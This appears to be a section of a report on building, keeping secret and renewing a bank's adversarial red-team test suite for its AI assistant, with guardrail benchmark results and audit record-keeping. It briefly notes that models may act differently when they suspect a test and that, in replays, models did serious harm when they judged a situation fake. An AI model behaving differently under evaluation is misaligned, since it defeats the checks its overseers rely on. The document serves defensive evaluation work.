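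*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen prompts before they reach the main model, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

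However, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, compared with ten of the new ones, and a guardrail that lets nearly everything through, as LlamaGuard-3-8B does, will do well on harmless conversations. Most of LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent decline came from this difference in the mix of prompts. It scored 51.1% on the public prompts and 24.8% on the new ones, but the published figures imply that it scored about 22% and 19% on the harmful prompts alone.

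This doesn't explain the result for Qwen3Guard, whose score on harmful prompts alone still fell from about 91% to roughly 30%. But the new prompts also differed in type. Many presented a request as business or research, while the public ones tended to be openly harmful. Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove the models had trained on the public prompts, and that selection may have favoured attacks likely to succeed. The study is good evidence that a high score on public prompts can be a poor guide to performance on other attacks, but it is only weak evidence about the cause.

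The bank can separate novelty from difficulty by writing a twin for each old case, with the same harm and technique but a new story. People who don't know which case is new should rate the two equally hard. If the assistant then fails on 2% of the old cases and 10% of the twins, it has probably been tuned to the old ones.

A model might also realise it is being tested and behave differently, even if it has never seen the answers. This is a reasonable worry, because in Anthropic's replays of its security incidents, described earlier, the models did serious harm only when they had concluded that something about the situation was fake. Those scenarios were newly built, so they don't show whether models recognise well-known public benchmarks. In any case, the bank should make its test emails look like real ones, with ordinary names, dates and signatures.

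### Secrecy and outside checks

Keeping tests secret protects them, but outsiders then have to trust the tester. A tester who publishes nothing could choose easy attacks without outsiders knowing.

MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, the stages of its judge and the judge's error rates, but withholds the exact attacks and the models inside the judge. It keeps the complete prompts, responses and labels for authorised auditors. Auditing so far has included a review of the attack code by one of its member organisations, which is useful but less independent than a review by someone with no stake in the benchmark.

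The secrecy is also incomplete because the 264 undisguised requests came from a public practice set. MLCommons plans to draw such requests from its confidential set in future.

Running a secret test can expose it. MLCommons tested only open models in version 1.0, partly because this let it control who kept the prompts. A company that rents a model from a supplier over the internet sends the supplier every test it runs. The bank should get a written promise that the supplier won't store the tests or train on them. If it can't get one, it should treat the tests as exposed.

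A few people at the bank who don't work on the assistant should hold the tests. They can give the engineers a total for each cell and a description of each weakness, with separate examples to work on. The bank can publish a digital fingerprint of the test file before the run, so that anyone who later sees the file can confirm that nobody changed it. An outside reviewer should have access to everything, including the failed cases.

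### When to renew

A fixed date is a useful backstop, especially as Iyer and colleagues estimated that about 18% of newly reported attacks add something to their taxonomy. But some events should prompt a renewal at once, and they don't all affect the same part of the suite:

| What has happened | What the bank should renew |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, or the bank changes its instructions | The random cases, with a new draw from the same list |
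| The assistant gets a new tool or a new group of users | The threat model and the map, then the cases |
| An attack or incident fits no row of the map | The map, and the list of cases |
| The assistant does much better on old cases than on new ones from the same list | The old cases |
| Someone leaks the tests, or engineers train on them | Every exposed case |
| The bank changes its refund rules | The scoring rules, and the check of the judge |
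| The old tests find nothing while searchers still find failures | The techniques, and the wording within each cell |

The bank needs enough old and new cases to compare them reliably. Suppose the assistant fails on two of 300 old cases and 12 of 300 new ones drawn at random from the same list. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time, so the bank should retire the old cases. If the counts were two and five, the bank should run more cases before deciding.

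### Keeping old and new results comparable

If the bank replaces the whole suite, it can no longer tell whether a change in the failure rate comes from the assistant or the tests. MLCommons faced this problem between versions 0.5 and 1.0 of its benchmark. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) states that fixed suites make results comparable, but that a red-teaming system should also discover new failures.

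The bank can split its suite into two parts. The first is a core of perhaps 300 cases that stays secret and unchanged across releases, so that the bank can track a trend. The second is a new random sample for each release, and the bank bases its formal claims on it because nobody could have tuned the assistant to it. If both parts come from the same list, comparing them also provides the check for tuning described above.

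When the suite has to change more deeply, the bank should do an overlap run, which means testing one version of the assistant on both the old suite and the new one. For example:

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, version 5 | 4% fail | 9% fail |
| Assistant, version 6 | not run | 7% fail |

On the new suite, the failure rate fell from 9% to 7%, though the designer would still need to check that a two-point fall is larger than chance would produce. Without the overlap run, the bank would see a rise from 4% to 7% and conclude that version 6 was worse.

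An evaluator who renews a suite can't convert all her old results by adding a constant, such as five points, because the new attacks may be much harder for one version of the system and no harder for another. If she can afford it, she should run several old versions on both the old and new suites. If only the judge has changed, she can save money by having the new judge rescore the old responses.

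### The record a reviewer needs

A reviewer who wasn't there should be able to work out what the bank tested and repeat the calculations. For the bank's launch, the record would contain at least the following:

| Item | What the bank would write down |
|---|---|
| Claim | The limit, confidence, version, number of attempts and scoring rule, with the date on which the bank fixed them |
| Map | The harms, techniques, languages, channels and turns, and the combinations that can't occur |
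| Generator | The lists, the rule for drawing cases, the exact version of any model that wrote attacks, and the searchers' skills and hours |
| Counts per cell | Goals, cases, attempts and failures, with random tests and searches kept apart |
| Weights | The severity weights of 1, 3, 10 and 30, who chose them, and the range they considered |
| Judge errors | The share of violations missed and of safe responses wrongly flagged, and the number and source of the human labels |
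| Exclusions | Harms, techniques and channels outside the claim, and every case dropped during testing, with the reason |

The designer should also report the definition of a kind of failure, the stopping rule, and any departure from the plan. A search that stopped because the money ran out supports weaker conclusions than one that stopped because three different teams found nothing.

Exact model versions matter more than they may seem to. MLCommons had a rule against testing any model used to build the attacks. After the run, it found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been used in one attack and was also on the test panel under a slightly different name. Maple and colleagues kept the result, disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change the model's grade. They could do this because they had recorded which model wrote which attack. They also report that two of the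 ten chosen models dropped out when a hosting service changed what it offered. Without that explanation, a reader who saw only the final eight might wonder whether MLCommons had removed two embarrassing results.

Official documents overlap with this list. The NIST report on benchmark statistics discussed earlier separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on a wider population, so the bank's entry for the generator must state which one its result measures. The guidance from nine countries and the European Union calls for comparisons to use the same scoring rules and graders, which a reviewer can check only if the bank has recorded both. MLCommons took part in an expert contribution on responsible disclosure of results to ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series of international standards on testing AI systems, and plans to contribute more to the series.

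The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is for companies that provide such models. A bank that builds an assistant on another company's model would mainly use the code to decide what to ask its supplier. The seven items are a working minimum for judging the evidence, and the bank's compliance staff should check them against the current text of whichever of these documents apply to the bank.
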